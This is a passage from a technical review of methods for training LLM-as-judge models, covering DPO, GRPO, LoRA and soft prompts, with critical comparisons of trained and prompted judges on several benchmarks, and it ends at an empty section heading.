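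Training on contrasting judgments requires wrong ones as well as right ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues sampled 20 judgments per prompt from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the verdicts to sort them into right and wrong, but this provides no contrast if all 20 are right. Huang and colleagues trained a second model to write a plausible argument for whichever verdict it was given, so that every pair could have both a right and a wrong judgment.

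DPO on judgments is different from DPO on the responses themselves, where y_w would be the list of dated events and y_l the repetitive answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains a reward model with DPO on responses. With the same data and settings, supervised training raised accuracy by 3.5 points on a general test and 1.9 on a legal one, while DPO raised it by 15.9 and 35.3. This shows how much a model can learn from also seeing the worse example, although the comparison does not involve written judgments.

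### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own judgments during training, and a program rewards those with the right verdict:

R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to train a judge. The method needs pairs and labels but no written judgments. If the dataset includes people's reasons, this reward ignores them.

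Most recent judges use an algorithm called *GRPO*, which compares several judgments of the same pair. Each judgment gets an *advantage*:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + η),

where η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of the history pair and six choose B. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct judgment gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct judgments and lowers it for the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards from that pair teach the model nothing.

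The full objective limits how far the model can move in one step. It maximises the average over the G judgments of

min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The ratio ρ_i is the judgment's current probability under the model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping removes any benefit from moving this ratio outside a narrow band in the direction the reward favours. The last term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

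Chen and colleagues used a more detailed reward. Their judge scores both responses from 1 to 10, earning 2 points if it gives the preferred response the higher score and losing 1.5 otherwise. It also earns smaller bonuses for scores close to the labelled ones and for a clear gap between its two scores. The trained judge gave the history answers 2 and 9. It correctly identified A's founding date as wrong in its reasoning, although it had no teacher-written reasoning to copy during training.

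### Training fewer numbers with LoRA

All four objectives can change every weight in the model or only a few added ones. *LoRA* leaves each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) U V

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 16, U is 4,096 by 16 and V is 16 by 4,096, so training changes only 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W contains. U starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. The constant α scales the change. De Oliveira and colleagues used a rank of 16 and an α of 32, which doubles the product of U and V.

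LoRA saves memory mainly because it updates few weights, and training software has to store several extra values for each weight it updates. Each training step still runs the whole model, so the saving in computation is much smaller. Soft prompts reduce the extra storage further by training only a few artificial prompt tokens and none of the model's weights.

### What the recipes achieved

The table shows one model from each of five projects. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

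| Judge | Base model | Training data | Objective | Test | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 680,000 preference pairs | DPO and supervised | Average of 7 pairwise benchmarks | 71.3% → 80.9% |
| J1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | Reinforcement learning | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | 32.3% → 42.0% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 100,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 | Reinforcement learning | PandaLM, human labels | 64.0% → 78.3% |
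| Think-J | Llama-3-8B | 9,832 pairs, 707 with written judgments | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | RewardBench | 68.8% → 84.1% |
| FARE-20B | gpt-oss-20B | 2.5 million examples | Repeated rejection sampling | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | 59.4% → 64.3% |

SFR-Judge was trained jointly to compare pairs of responses, rate single responses and check whether a response meets a requirement. About 70% of its training data were judgments with reasons and 15% were bare verdicts. In the remaining 15%, the model had to reconstruct the responses from a request and a finished judgment. This reconstruction task added only 0.6 points to pairwise accuracy and slightly worsened single ratings. DPO mattered far more, since supervised training alone raised the pairwise average only from 71.3% to 73.2%.

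The SFR-Judge scores are probably too high. On six of the seven pairwise benchmarks, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran each judge with the responses in both orders and reported the better result. This can inflate the score of a judge that favours one position. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.4% on JudgeBench in one order and 42.3% in the other, an average of about 55%. Other judges in the SFR-Judge comparison were scored the same way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

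J1's most useful experiment concerned position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one 8B judge on each pair in a single random order and another on both orders. They trained a third on both orders but rewarded it only if it was right both times. The table shows results on 12,700 pairs with objectively correct answers:

| Training | Accuracy in one order | Consistent accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
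|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, reward only if right twice | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders did not reduce flips here, although it did on JudgeBench. It may not be enough because of how the judge is rewarded. On a pair the judge can't tell apart, always answering A is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average reward is 0.5, the same as for tossing a coin. If the judge is rewarded only when it is right in both orders, always answering A earns nothing, while tossing a coin earns 0.25 on average, so only this stricter reward penalizes position bias. *J4R* (2026) addresses the same problem by changing the GRPO algorithm.

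Whitehouse and colleagues used the same pairs to train a judge that scores one response at a time. The judge earned a reward when it gave the better response the higher score, so training needed no labelled scores. This 8B judge reached a consistent accuracy of 53.8%, well above the best pairwise judge, and gave tied scores on 9.4% of pairs. At 70B, the lead shrank to 3.8 points on this test, and the two kinds of judge did equally well on JudgeBench.

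### Does supervised training fail when judging needs reasoning?

Chen and colleagues argue that supervised training helps less when a comparison needs more reasoning. They divided PandaLM into five categories by the source of the request and had GPT-4 rate how much reasoning each comparison needed. Then they compared Qwen2.5-7B before training, after supervised training and after reinforcement learning. The last two columns show gains in F1:

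| Category | Comparisons that need reasoning | Gain from supervised training | Further gain with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | +15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | +8.4 | +1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | +14.1 | +2.3 |
| Everyday tools | 24.2% | +3.6 | +4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | +5.6 | +4.5 |

The evidence that supervised training helps less when more reasoning is needed is weak. With only five categories, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about 17% of the time. The advantage of reinforcement learning grows much more consistently with the need for reasoning, and a correlation that strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

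But the supervised judge gives its scores for the history pair before explaining them, whereas the reinforcement-learning judge reasons first. Part of the difference may therefore come from this order rather than from the training objective.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the training objective matters too. They used supervised training on correct judgments only, with the reasoning written before the verdict, and compared this with their full method, which also learns from wrong judgments. With HelpSteer2 as training data, Llama-3-8B scored 74.8% on RewardBench after supervised training and 84.1% after the full method. Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.8% and 85.3%.

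### How 707 examples went so far

Huang and colleagues began with 10,000 pairs from a carefully checked preference dataset. They kept the 1,496 that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts, then cut these to 707 by removing similar requests and checking the labels. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the judgments for these pairs. Supervised training on these judgments alone raised Llama-3-8B from 68.8% to 76.5% on RewardBench and Qwen2.5-7B from 77.4% to 80.0%.

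The elaborate selection probably contributed little. Llama reached 75.4% accuracy after training on a random 1,000 pairs from a version of the same dataset, and 76.1% after training on 1,000 pairs it had previously got wrong. With about 3,000 test pairs, the standard error of each score is about 0.8 points. The source of the pairs made a much bigger difference. With 1,000 random pairs from the noisier Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy was only 68.3%. Training on judgments written by DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, also worked much worse than training on those by R1.

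These examples seem to give the model a useful way of reasoning that later training can refine. Llama reached 80.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 84.1% when it trained on the examples first. De Oliveira and colleagues found that reinforcement learning depended more heavily on this first stage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on medical comparisons, using about 48,000 judgments written by Claude Opus 4.6 for supervised training and 27,000 pairs for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone left average accuracy 6 points below the original model's. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning gave the best result, 81%.

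J1 and JudgeLRM both improved with reinforcement learning alone, so a supervised stage isn't always necessary. It may matter more when the base model knows little about the subject. *FairJudge* uses both stages and adds DPO between them, where the rejected examples are wrong judgments that favour an answer for its position, length or format. Its 8B judge matched 76.8% of PandaLM's human labels. Leaving out any one of the three stages lowered agreement by 1.1 to 2.8 points, but with about 1,000 test items, some of these differences could be noise.

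There is better evidence that reinforcement learning outperforms DPO. J1 was trained with reinforcement learning on the same pairs as an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, which had two rounds of DPO. On a large benchmark of human preferences and correct answers, J1 scored 59.8% to EvalPlanner's 54.1% at 8B parameters, and 69.6% to 67.9% at 70B. Huang and colleagues found gaps of only 0.9 and 2.0 points between their two methods. But DPO is simpler to run, since the developer can generate all the judgments before training starts.

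### Results that newer models have overtaken

Several of these projects reported beating GPT-4o or o1-mini, which are now old models. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, J1-70B had the highest consistent accuracy on JudgeBench among the earlier trained judges, at 60.0%. With only a prompt, the much smaller gpt-oss-20B reached 59.4%, gpt-oss-120B 70.3% and GPT-5 84.9%. FARE-20B, at 64.3%, also scored below gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5. The published version of *J1* adds a 32B judge based on Qwen that beats OpenAI's o3, which is also no longer current, on some benchmarks.

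Think-J's largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, scored 90.5% on RewardBench. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Qwen3-4B scored 89.7% with thinking turned on, though it has an eighth as many parameters and had not been trained as a judge. The two studies may average the benchmark's categories differently, but a newer reasoning model provides much of the improvement that Think-J gained from training.

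JudgeLRM's result on PandaLM has held up better. In *FairJudge*'s tests, JudgeLRM-7B matched 78.3% of the human labels, compared with 72.8% for the untrained Qwen2.5-72B and 64.8% for DeepSeek-V3, though neither of those is a current frontier model. FARE-8B still beat GPT-5 on comparisons of tool use, by 80.3% to 75.8%. Its training data for that task included originally correct function calls with deliberately inserted errors, which may explain the advantage.

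### Common faults and how to spot them

A judge may learn the output format without learning to judge. Chen and colleagues' supervised judge gave both answers to a history question a 5 and described both as relevant and accurate. It then called "the response" repetitive without specifying which one. A program could easily read these scores, but the verdict was wrong.

Overall accuracy can rise just because training makes more verdicts readable. Suppose a base model gives a readable verdict on 80% of pairs and is right on 75% of those, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If training makes every verdict readable and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 75%. Developers should therefore report the share of unreadable verdicts separately and compare accuracy on the readable ones. De Oliveira and colleagues do this and also run the judge three times on each pair, which shows whether its verdict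 is stable. Formatting still matters during training. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for a wrong format, their 32B judge's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 90.5% to 79.4%.

Unbalanced labels can create position bias, and even a small imbalance can have a large effect. Suppose A is the label for 60% of the training pairs. On pairs the model can't tell apart, cross-entropy is lowest when it assigns a probability of 0.6 to A. A judge that always outputs the more probable letter will then answer A on all of these pairs. This bias shows up as too many A verdicts on a balanced test set, or as a difference in accuracy between the two orders.

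Putting both orders of each pair in the training data balances the labels exactly, but the base model's own bias may remain. Training can also reverse a bias. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B favoured the first answer on 13.0% of pairs and the second on 9.9%. The trained model, JudgeLRM-7B, favoured the first on 5.4% and the second on 10.1%. It was more consistent overall, but the gap between the two positions had grown.

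A student can also copy its teacher's biases. If GPT-4 provides the labels and tends to prefer longer answers, a student that matches the labels perfectly will prefer them too. Keeping only the teacher's judgments that agree with human labels removes wrong verdicts, but some of the remaining judgments may be right for bad reasons. A judge that agrees with its teacher much more than with people may have learned the teacher's biases. JudgeLM-33B, an earlier judge trained on GPT-4's judgments, matched 89.0% of GPT-4's labels on one test set and 75.2% of human labels on another, though the different test sets could explain some of this gap.

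In a cleaner check, people and the teacher label the same few hundred pairs, and the developer looks only at the pairs on which they disagree. If the student mostly agrees with the teacher on these pairs, it has probably learned the teacher's preferences as well as its skill.

If the score on the development pairs is still rising at the last checkpoint, that is a sign that training stopped too early and the judge is less accurate than it could be. Huang and colleagues repeated their DPO stage three times. On HH-RLHF, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.4% and then to 78.9%, so a fourth round might have helped. On HelpSteer2, it fell from 83.2% to 82.5% and then returned to 83.2%, so further rounds would probably have wasted computing time. The reward on the training pairs is a less reliable guide because it can keep rising while the judge merely memorises them.

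A judge should be scored on different pairs from those used to choose its checkpoint. Whitehouse and colleagues chose J1's checkpoints by accuracy on RewardBench and also reported results on it, so J1's RewardBench scores are probably slightly too high. Its results on other benchmarks don't have this problem. Huang and colleagues reported whichever of DPO and reinforcement learning did better in each case, which has a similar effect.

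## Trained and prompted judges on the same task

Newer models with only a prompt now beat many older trained judges on general benchmarks. A small trained judge can still do better on a narrow task, especially if people's preferences there differ from a general model's default judgments. Such a result is stronger evidence for training if the prompted judge had a full rubric and labelled examples and was allowed to reason before answering.

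### Where readers want an advertisement

*LLMAdBench* tests judges on where readers prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The researchers matched each of 258 conversations with one advertisement and placed it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, so the versions differ only in the advertisement's position and small changes to its wording. For each conversation, annotators compared all six pairs of positions, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark. For each pair, they chose A, B or a tie on six questions, such as which version reads more smoothly, which advertisement is easier to notice and which version they prefer overall.

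The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a judge with DPO and LoRA on 80% of the conversations. The judgments that DPO contrasted were only verdicts, without explanations. If the annotator chose A, A was the right judgment, and B and a tie were both wrong. After adding copies with the two versions swapped, the researchers had 23,530 training examples for marked advertisements and 21,381 for unmarked ones. These examples came from only about 7,400 human judgments for each kind of advertisement, on about 1,240 pairs.

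The prompted side consisted of eight large models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their prompt explained the six questions but contained no labelled examples. It also told the models not to write a step-by-step analysis, and to give each choice before a reason of under 15 words, so the written reason could not affect the choice. This table gives agreement with people on the held-out conversations, with ties counted like any other answer:

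| Judge | Marked advertisements | Unmarked advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.25% | 36.52% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.54% | 55.76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.85% | 50.32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.14% | 49.92% |
| Majority vote of the eight prompted models | 47.87% | 50.43% |

People chose A in about 40% of the test cases and B in about 40%, so a judge that always gave the same letter would have agreed with them about 40% of the time. Before training, Qwen did no better. Training raised its agreement by 10.3 points on marked advertisements and 19.2 on unmarked ones, which put it ahead of all eight prompted models. Most of the gain came in the first two of five passes through the training data (epochs).

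The trained judge's lead over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from ties. The next table separates the cases in which people called a tie from those in which they had a preference, averaging over preferences for A and for B:

| Judge | Marked, tie | Marked, preference | Unmarked, tie | Unmarked, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 5.8% | 49.1% | 22.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 20.5% | 58.2% | 52.5% | 56.4% |
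| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 59.2% | 3.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5% | 53.7% | 38.2% | 52.3% |

When people had a preference, GPT-5.4 picked their choice slightly more often than the trained judge did, partly because it hardly ever declared a tie, despite instructions to do so when uncertain. Gemini declared more ties, and the trained judge matched people's preferences more often than Gemini did in both conditions. Much of what Qwen learned from training may therefore be how to predict when these annotators call two versions equal. Adding a few labelled ties to the prompt might have taught GPT-5.4 some of this too.

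The models also seem to have misjudged which advertisement positions readers prefer. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model with ties to turn the overall preferences into a share for each of the four positions. Readers liked the late position best when advertisements had no sponsorship mark (a share of 0.352) and the position after the answer best when they had one (0.364). Seven of the eight prompted models preferred the position after the answer in both conditions, and the eighth did so only for marked advertisements. Claude Opus 4.6 gave that position a share of 0.846 for marked advertisements, more than twice the human figure.

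A trained judge could learn how readers usually rank the four positions without learning much about how an advertisement fits a particular answer. Testing it on new conversations doesn't rule this out, because the same four positions appear in all of them. A useful baseline would be a table of the most common human answer to each question for each pair of positions. If the table did as well as the trained judge, a developer could put the same information in a prompt.

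The lead on marked advertisements is also less certain than the published statistics imply. The test has 3,714 rows, but a fifth of the conversations would contain only about 1,870 human judgments, so about half the rows are probably repeats, such as copies in the other order. The published McNemar test counts every row separately and gives a statistic of 6.9 for the smallest lead, 2.4 points over Gemini. If judges are usually right on both copies or wrong on both, the correct statistic could be as low as about 3.4, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 0.05 level. The leads on unmarked advertisements are large enough to remain significant after this correction.

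There is also no good evidence that the trained judge is more consistent. The researchers ran the swap test only on the eight prompted models. The trained judge was right on 49.4% of the marked cases in which people preferred A and 67.1% of those in which they preferred B. Because the researchers randomised the order, a judge that ignored order would do about equally well on both. The difference of almost 18 points implies that order decided at least that share of these verdicts, and the true share could be much higher. For GPT-5.4, for example, the difference was only 8 points, but the measured swap error on marked advertisements was 21.2%. Training did greatly reduce Qwen's order bias, since the difference was 58 points before training.

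### Rating critiques of arguments

A trained judge also did well on a task that depends more on reasoning. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduced LMCA, a collection of short argumentative texts, each with critiques, on topics including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can agree on whether a particular objection is good, even though they often disagree about the right conclusion on such questions. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including whether its claims are correct and how central the point it attacks is to the argument, and then give an overall rating. By August 2026, LMCA had 1,461 critiques of 560 texts (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

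One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what someone believes. In a better critique, the second premise is identified as the moral one, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, however, gave the first critique 0.9 after writing a long analysis.

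A judge of LMCA rates one critique at a time, but its score depends on how it orders pairs of critiques. Suppose an expert rates critique i above critique j, with ratings r_i and r_j. The loss on this pair is

- 0 if the judge also rates i higher,
- (r_i − r_j) / 2 if the judge gives them the same rating,
- r_i − r_j if the judge rates j higher.

The *weighted pairwise ranking error* averages these losses over all pairs of critiques of a text, and then over all texts. The loss is only 0.02 for reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43, but about 1 for reversing the two critiques of the Dahlia argument. In the 2025 tests, random ratings had an error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080.

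*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge fine-tuned from Qwen 3.6-27B on this dataset. The judge is prompted for a single digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the probability-weighted mean of the ten digits. This takes one pass through the model and always produces the same rating for the same critique. It also makes training easier, because experts only need to supply ratings, not written reasoning.

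The researchers could have trained the judge only to make its average match the expert's rating. But if the expert's rating corresponds to a 3, a model could match it by giving 0 and 6 a probability of one half each, which would be a strange way to express moderate doubt. They instead trained the model towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating μ:

q(k) ∝ exp(−(k − μ)² / (2σ²)), for k = 0, 1, …, 9,

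with the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ_k q(k) log P(k).

For example, with μ = 3 and σ = 1, the target gives 3 a probability of 0.40, 2 and 4 about 0.24 each, and 1 and 5 about 0.05 each. Near misses therefore receive only a small penalty, which makes sense because an expert might easily have given a slightly different rating.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a rank-16 LoRA for three epochs on each training set. The trained judge beat its base model on all five test sets and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. It often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison was fair to the two Claude models in some respects, since they reasoned in full before each rating and the researchers averaged three ratings, but the models don't seem to have seen any rated examples.

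Longer training helped a lot in the one case where the researchers tried it. On the fourth split, they trained for 12 epochs and held back a quarter of the training texts as a development set, which left 262 critiques to train on instead of 343:

| Test on the fourth split | Base model | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English critiques | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

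In a separate small test, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.0501 with reasoning and 0.0651 without, so a fully trained 27B judge might come close to it. But this comparison rests on one split, and even with 255 texts, the confidence intervals on Cooper and colleagues' error estimates were about ±0.02. By August 2026, Opus 5 had also replaced Opus 4.8 as the strongest prompted model, with the highest score on Cooper and colleagues' index of conceptual reasoning, in which LMCA has a weight of 60%.

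A prompted judge could use the same expert ratings as examples. Cooper and colleagues already do this to grade new critiques written by a model. They give the judge the rubric and the existing critiques of the same text with their ratings, and report that the results are fairly accurate. In their earlier paper, they found that examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes. The training study would have been more informative if Opus 4.8 had received a few dozen of the ratings that Qwen trained on.

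This matters more because one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique. Training can teach a judge Cooper's standards, such as how much detail a good objection needs. A model prompted without examples has only the rubric. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports LMCA scores as the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the ratings are noisy.

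### Better judgment or a dislike of AI writing

Most of the trained judge's improvement came from recognising bad critiques, most of which were written by models. In one test set, the expert gave a rating of 0.1 or lower to 58 critiques written by models and 42 written by people. The base model rated 29% of these model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. The trained judge rated none of them that high.

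A judge could achieve part of this by learning to distrust text that reads like a model's. Cooper and colleagues warned about this in 2025, because the model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak and the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong. They also picked some of the model-written critiques because the best judges disagreed about them or wrongly rated them highly. The base model's mistakes on such critiques are probably more common in LMCA than in ordinary use, so training may have more room to help.

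To check for this shortcut, the researchers tested the judge on rewritten critiques. It kept its advantage over the base model, and its ratings stayed very close to those it gave the originals, so it probably had not simply memorised typical phrases. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear, because the trained judge did worse than the base model on two of the five splits. Short training seems to have been part of the problem, since the judge trained for 12 epochs had almost as low an error on the translations as on the English critiques.

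Rewriting and translation can leave other clues in place, such as a critique's length or level of detail. A more direct test would measure the ranking error separately for model-written and human-written critiques. A judge that only recognised the author's style would improve when the two kinds are mixed, but hardly at all within either kind.

### A larger prompted judge against a smaller trained one

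Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, got better results from a prompted judge than from a trained one. They used the judges to improve a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model wrote several continuations of a text, the judge compared them in pairs, and the researchers then trained the model on the best and worst with DPO. The prompted judge was gpt-oss-120B, given a prompt without examples. The trained judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before choosing.

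The table shows how well the small model did after training with each judge on eight continuations at a time. The first two rows give its win rate against its earlier version. The last row gives its average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which started at 47.6%.

| Measure | Trained Llama judge | Prompted gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the writing | 72.1% | 84.3% |
| Coherence | 72.7% | 86.8% |
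| Standard tests | 49.6% | 51.1% |

The large differences in the first two rows are hard to interpret because gpt-oss-120B also picked the winners. A model trained on gpt-oss-120B's judgments will do well when gpt-oss-120B grades it, even if other readers would see less improvement. The difference was only 1.5 points on the standard tests, which don't depend on a judge in this way. The prompted judge was also 15 times the size of the trained one, so the result doesn't show that prompting is the better method for a given model.

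Training data may also have limited the trained judge's performance. Tan and colleagues had no human labels for this task. They made most of the training pairs by asking a larger Llama model to spoil the original continuation of a text, and the original was always the correct choice. Training raised the judge's accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind from near chance to over 90%. But the judge was then used to compare several attempts by the same weak model, none of them deliberately spoiled. A judge trained on real preferences between such attempts might have done better, so the comparison mainly shows the risk of training a judge on artificial pairs unlike those it will compare.

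### Training a prompt instead of the model

Soft prompts are trained artificial tokens that a developer puts in front of the ordinary prompt, and they fall between prompting and fine-tuning. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tried them on judges that rate an online shop's chatbot from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They trained on 9,615 labelled replies and tested on 1,941, and three people rated each reply.

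An ordinary token enters the model as a list of numbers from a fixed table. An artificial token is a list of the same length whose numbers training can set freely. Janusko and colleagues used 32 artificial tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token, so this makes 131,072 trainable numbers. Training uses the standard cross-entropy loss on the correct rating.

The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which works much like weighted kappa. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the judge disagrees with people more than chance would predict.

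Soft prompts did better than a short rubric for all four models tested, two from the Qwen family and two from Llama, on each of the three criteria. Some gains were very large, such as the rise in alpha on bias from −0.762 to 0.746 for Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The 9B Qwen judge agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria, while the smaller Llama agreed with them less than either GPT model did.

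However, the untrained models' failures had little to do with judging. The Qwen models gave nearly every reply a 1 or 2 for bias and toxicity. Llama-3.1-8B partly inverted the toxicity scale, on which 5 means harmless, and its alpha was −0.539. Reversing its ratings raised this to 0.391. Van den Burg and colleagues' fitted mapping from model labels to human labels can correct this kind of mistake with far fewer labels.

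Llama's alpha on toxicity also rose, to 0.644, when Janusko and colleagues replaced the short rubric with the longer guideline that the annotators had used. With the short rubric and a soft prompt, it averaged 0.752 over three training runs, so the guideline alone achieved about nine-tenths of the soft prompt's improvement. On bias and personalisation, the guideline helped some models and hurt others.

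The two GPT models received only the short rubric. The guideline raised agreement on toxicity for all four local models, so it might also have helped the GPT models and narrowed Qwen's lead over them. The researchers also used test-set results to choose the better of two starting points for each soft prompt, which slightly favours the trained judges. This choice matters less for Qwen 9B, whose results varied little between training runs, than for the smallest Llama.

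Other tests show that the artificial tokens learn something about the task. Random, untrained tokens sometimes helped the failing models, but trained ones nearly always did better. Qwen 9B agreed with people just as well when the researchers removed the rubric and left only the trained tokens, although they also restricted its answer to the five digits in this test. Llama did worse without the rubric, and its alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. On ToxiGen, a separate set of 940 texts, the trained tokens improved agreement for all four models, but the best alpha was only 0.619.

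Janusko and colleagues didn't test few-shot prompts or LoRA, so it's unclear from their results whether soft prompts make better use of the 9,615 labels than other kinds of training would. It's also unclear how much of the improvement could have come from putting a handful of rated examples in the prompt. That gap seems important because one of the main faults was a misunderstanding of the scale.

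### The same labels in the prompt and in the weights

In the comparisons so far, only the trained judge learned from the labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, gave the same labels to both trained and prompted judges, though with very small models. The judges were scalar reward models built from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and they predicted which of two responses a particular user would prefer, based on pairs the user had already judged.

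One version reads the user's earlier pairs as part of its input, which is in-context learning. Another version, called MRM, comes from *One Adapts to Any* (2026) and uses the pairs to fine-tune a small set of numbers for each user. Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, also stores the pairs in the weights, but with a simple formula that needs no ordinary training run. All of these models had first trained on data from many users. The table gives accuracy on new pairs from three datasets:

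| Model and method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, no information about the user | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 0.5B, earlier pairs in the input | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 0.5B, fine-tuned for each user (MRM) | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 0.5B, pairs written into weights (P-TTT) | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama 1B, no information about the user | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
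| Llama 1B, earlier pairs in the input | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned for each user (MRM) | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| Llama 1B, pairs written into weights (P-TTT) | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

P-TTT beat in-context learning, which puts the pairs in the input, by 3.5 to 22.6 points across all six cases. Fine-tuning for each user also beat in-context learning in five of the six, though sometimes narrowly. In the sixth, UF-P-4 with Qwen, in-context learning did about a point better.

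To find out why in-context learning did so badly, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the user's earlier pairs. The swapped pairs describe a user with the opposite taste, so a judge that learns taste from them should usually change its predictions. The in-context models changed only 14% of the predictions they had originally got right, compared with 78% for P-TTT.

The in-context models used the earlier pairs, but not to learn the user's preferences. Including the pairs raised Qwen's accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from 48% to 97%, but on new data it reached only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked before. Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem.

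P-TTT makes such a shortcut harder, because the direction of each preference is part of its formula. The model represents each response as a list of numbers k, taken from inside the network at the response's last token. For each earlier pair, the method changes one of the model's weight matrices W:

W ← W + η v (k₊)ᵀ − η v (k₋)ᵀ.

Here k₊ represents the chosen response, k₋ the rejected one, v a direction linked to high scores, and η the size of the step. In a simplified model with a single layer, the score of a new response with representation k then changes by

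Δr = c × Σ_i (k₊,i − k₋,i) · k,

where c is a constant. If c is positive, a new response gains if it resembles the responses the user chose more than those the user rejected. Suppose there is one earlier pair, and the new response has a similarity of 0.8 to the chosen response and 0.3 to the rejected one. Its score rises by 0.5c. With the labels reversed, it falls by 0.5c. The prediction still doesn't always change, because the score also includes what the model learned from all the other users.

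These results come closest here to a fair comparison, but we can infer little from them about a large prompted judge, because models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters are much worse at learning from examples than current frontier models. The users were also artificial. PersonalLLM, for instance, simulates each one by combining the scores of several existing reward models. Real people are less consistent, which could hurt a method that relies so directly on each label.

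The reversal test is useful for any prompted judge with labelled examples. A developer can swap the winner and loser in every example and count how many verdicts change. If almost none do, the judge may be learning the format or something about the topic from the examples, but it is not learning what the labeller prefers. A strong model might also ignore reversed labels because they contradict its instructions, so the test works best on questions of taste, where either preference is reasonable.

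### The experiment that is still needed

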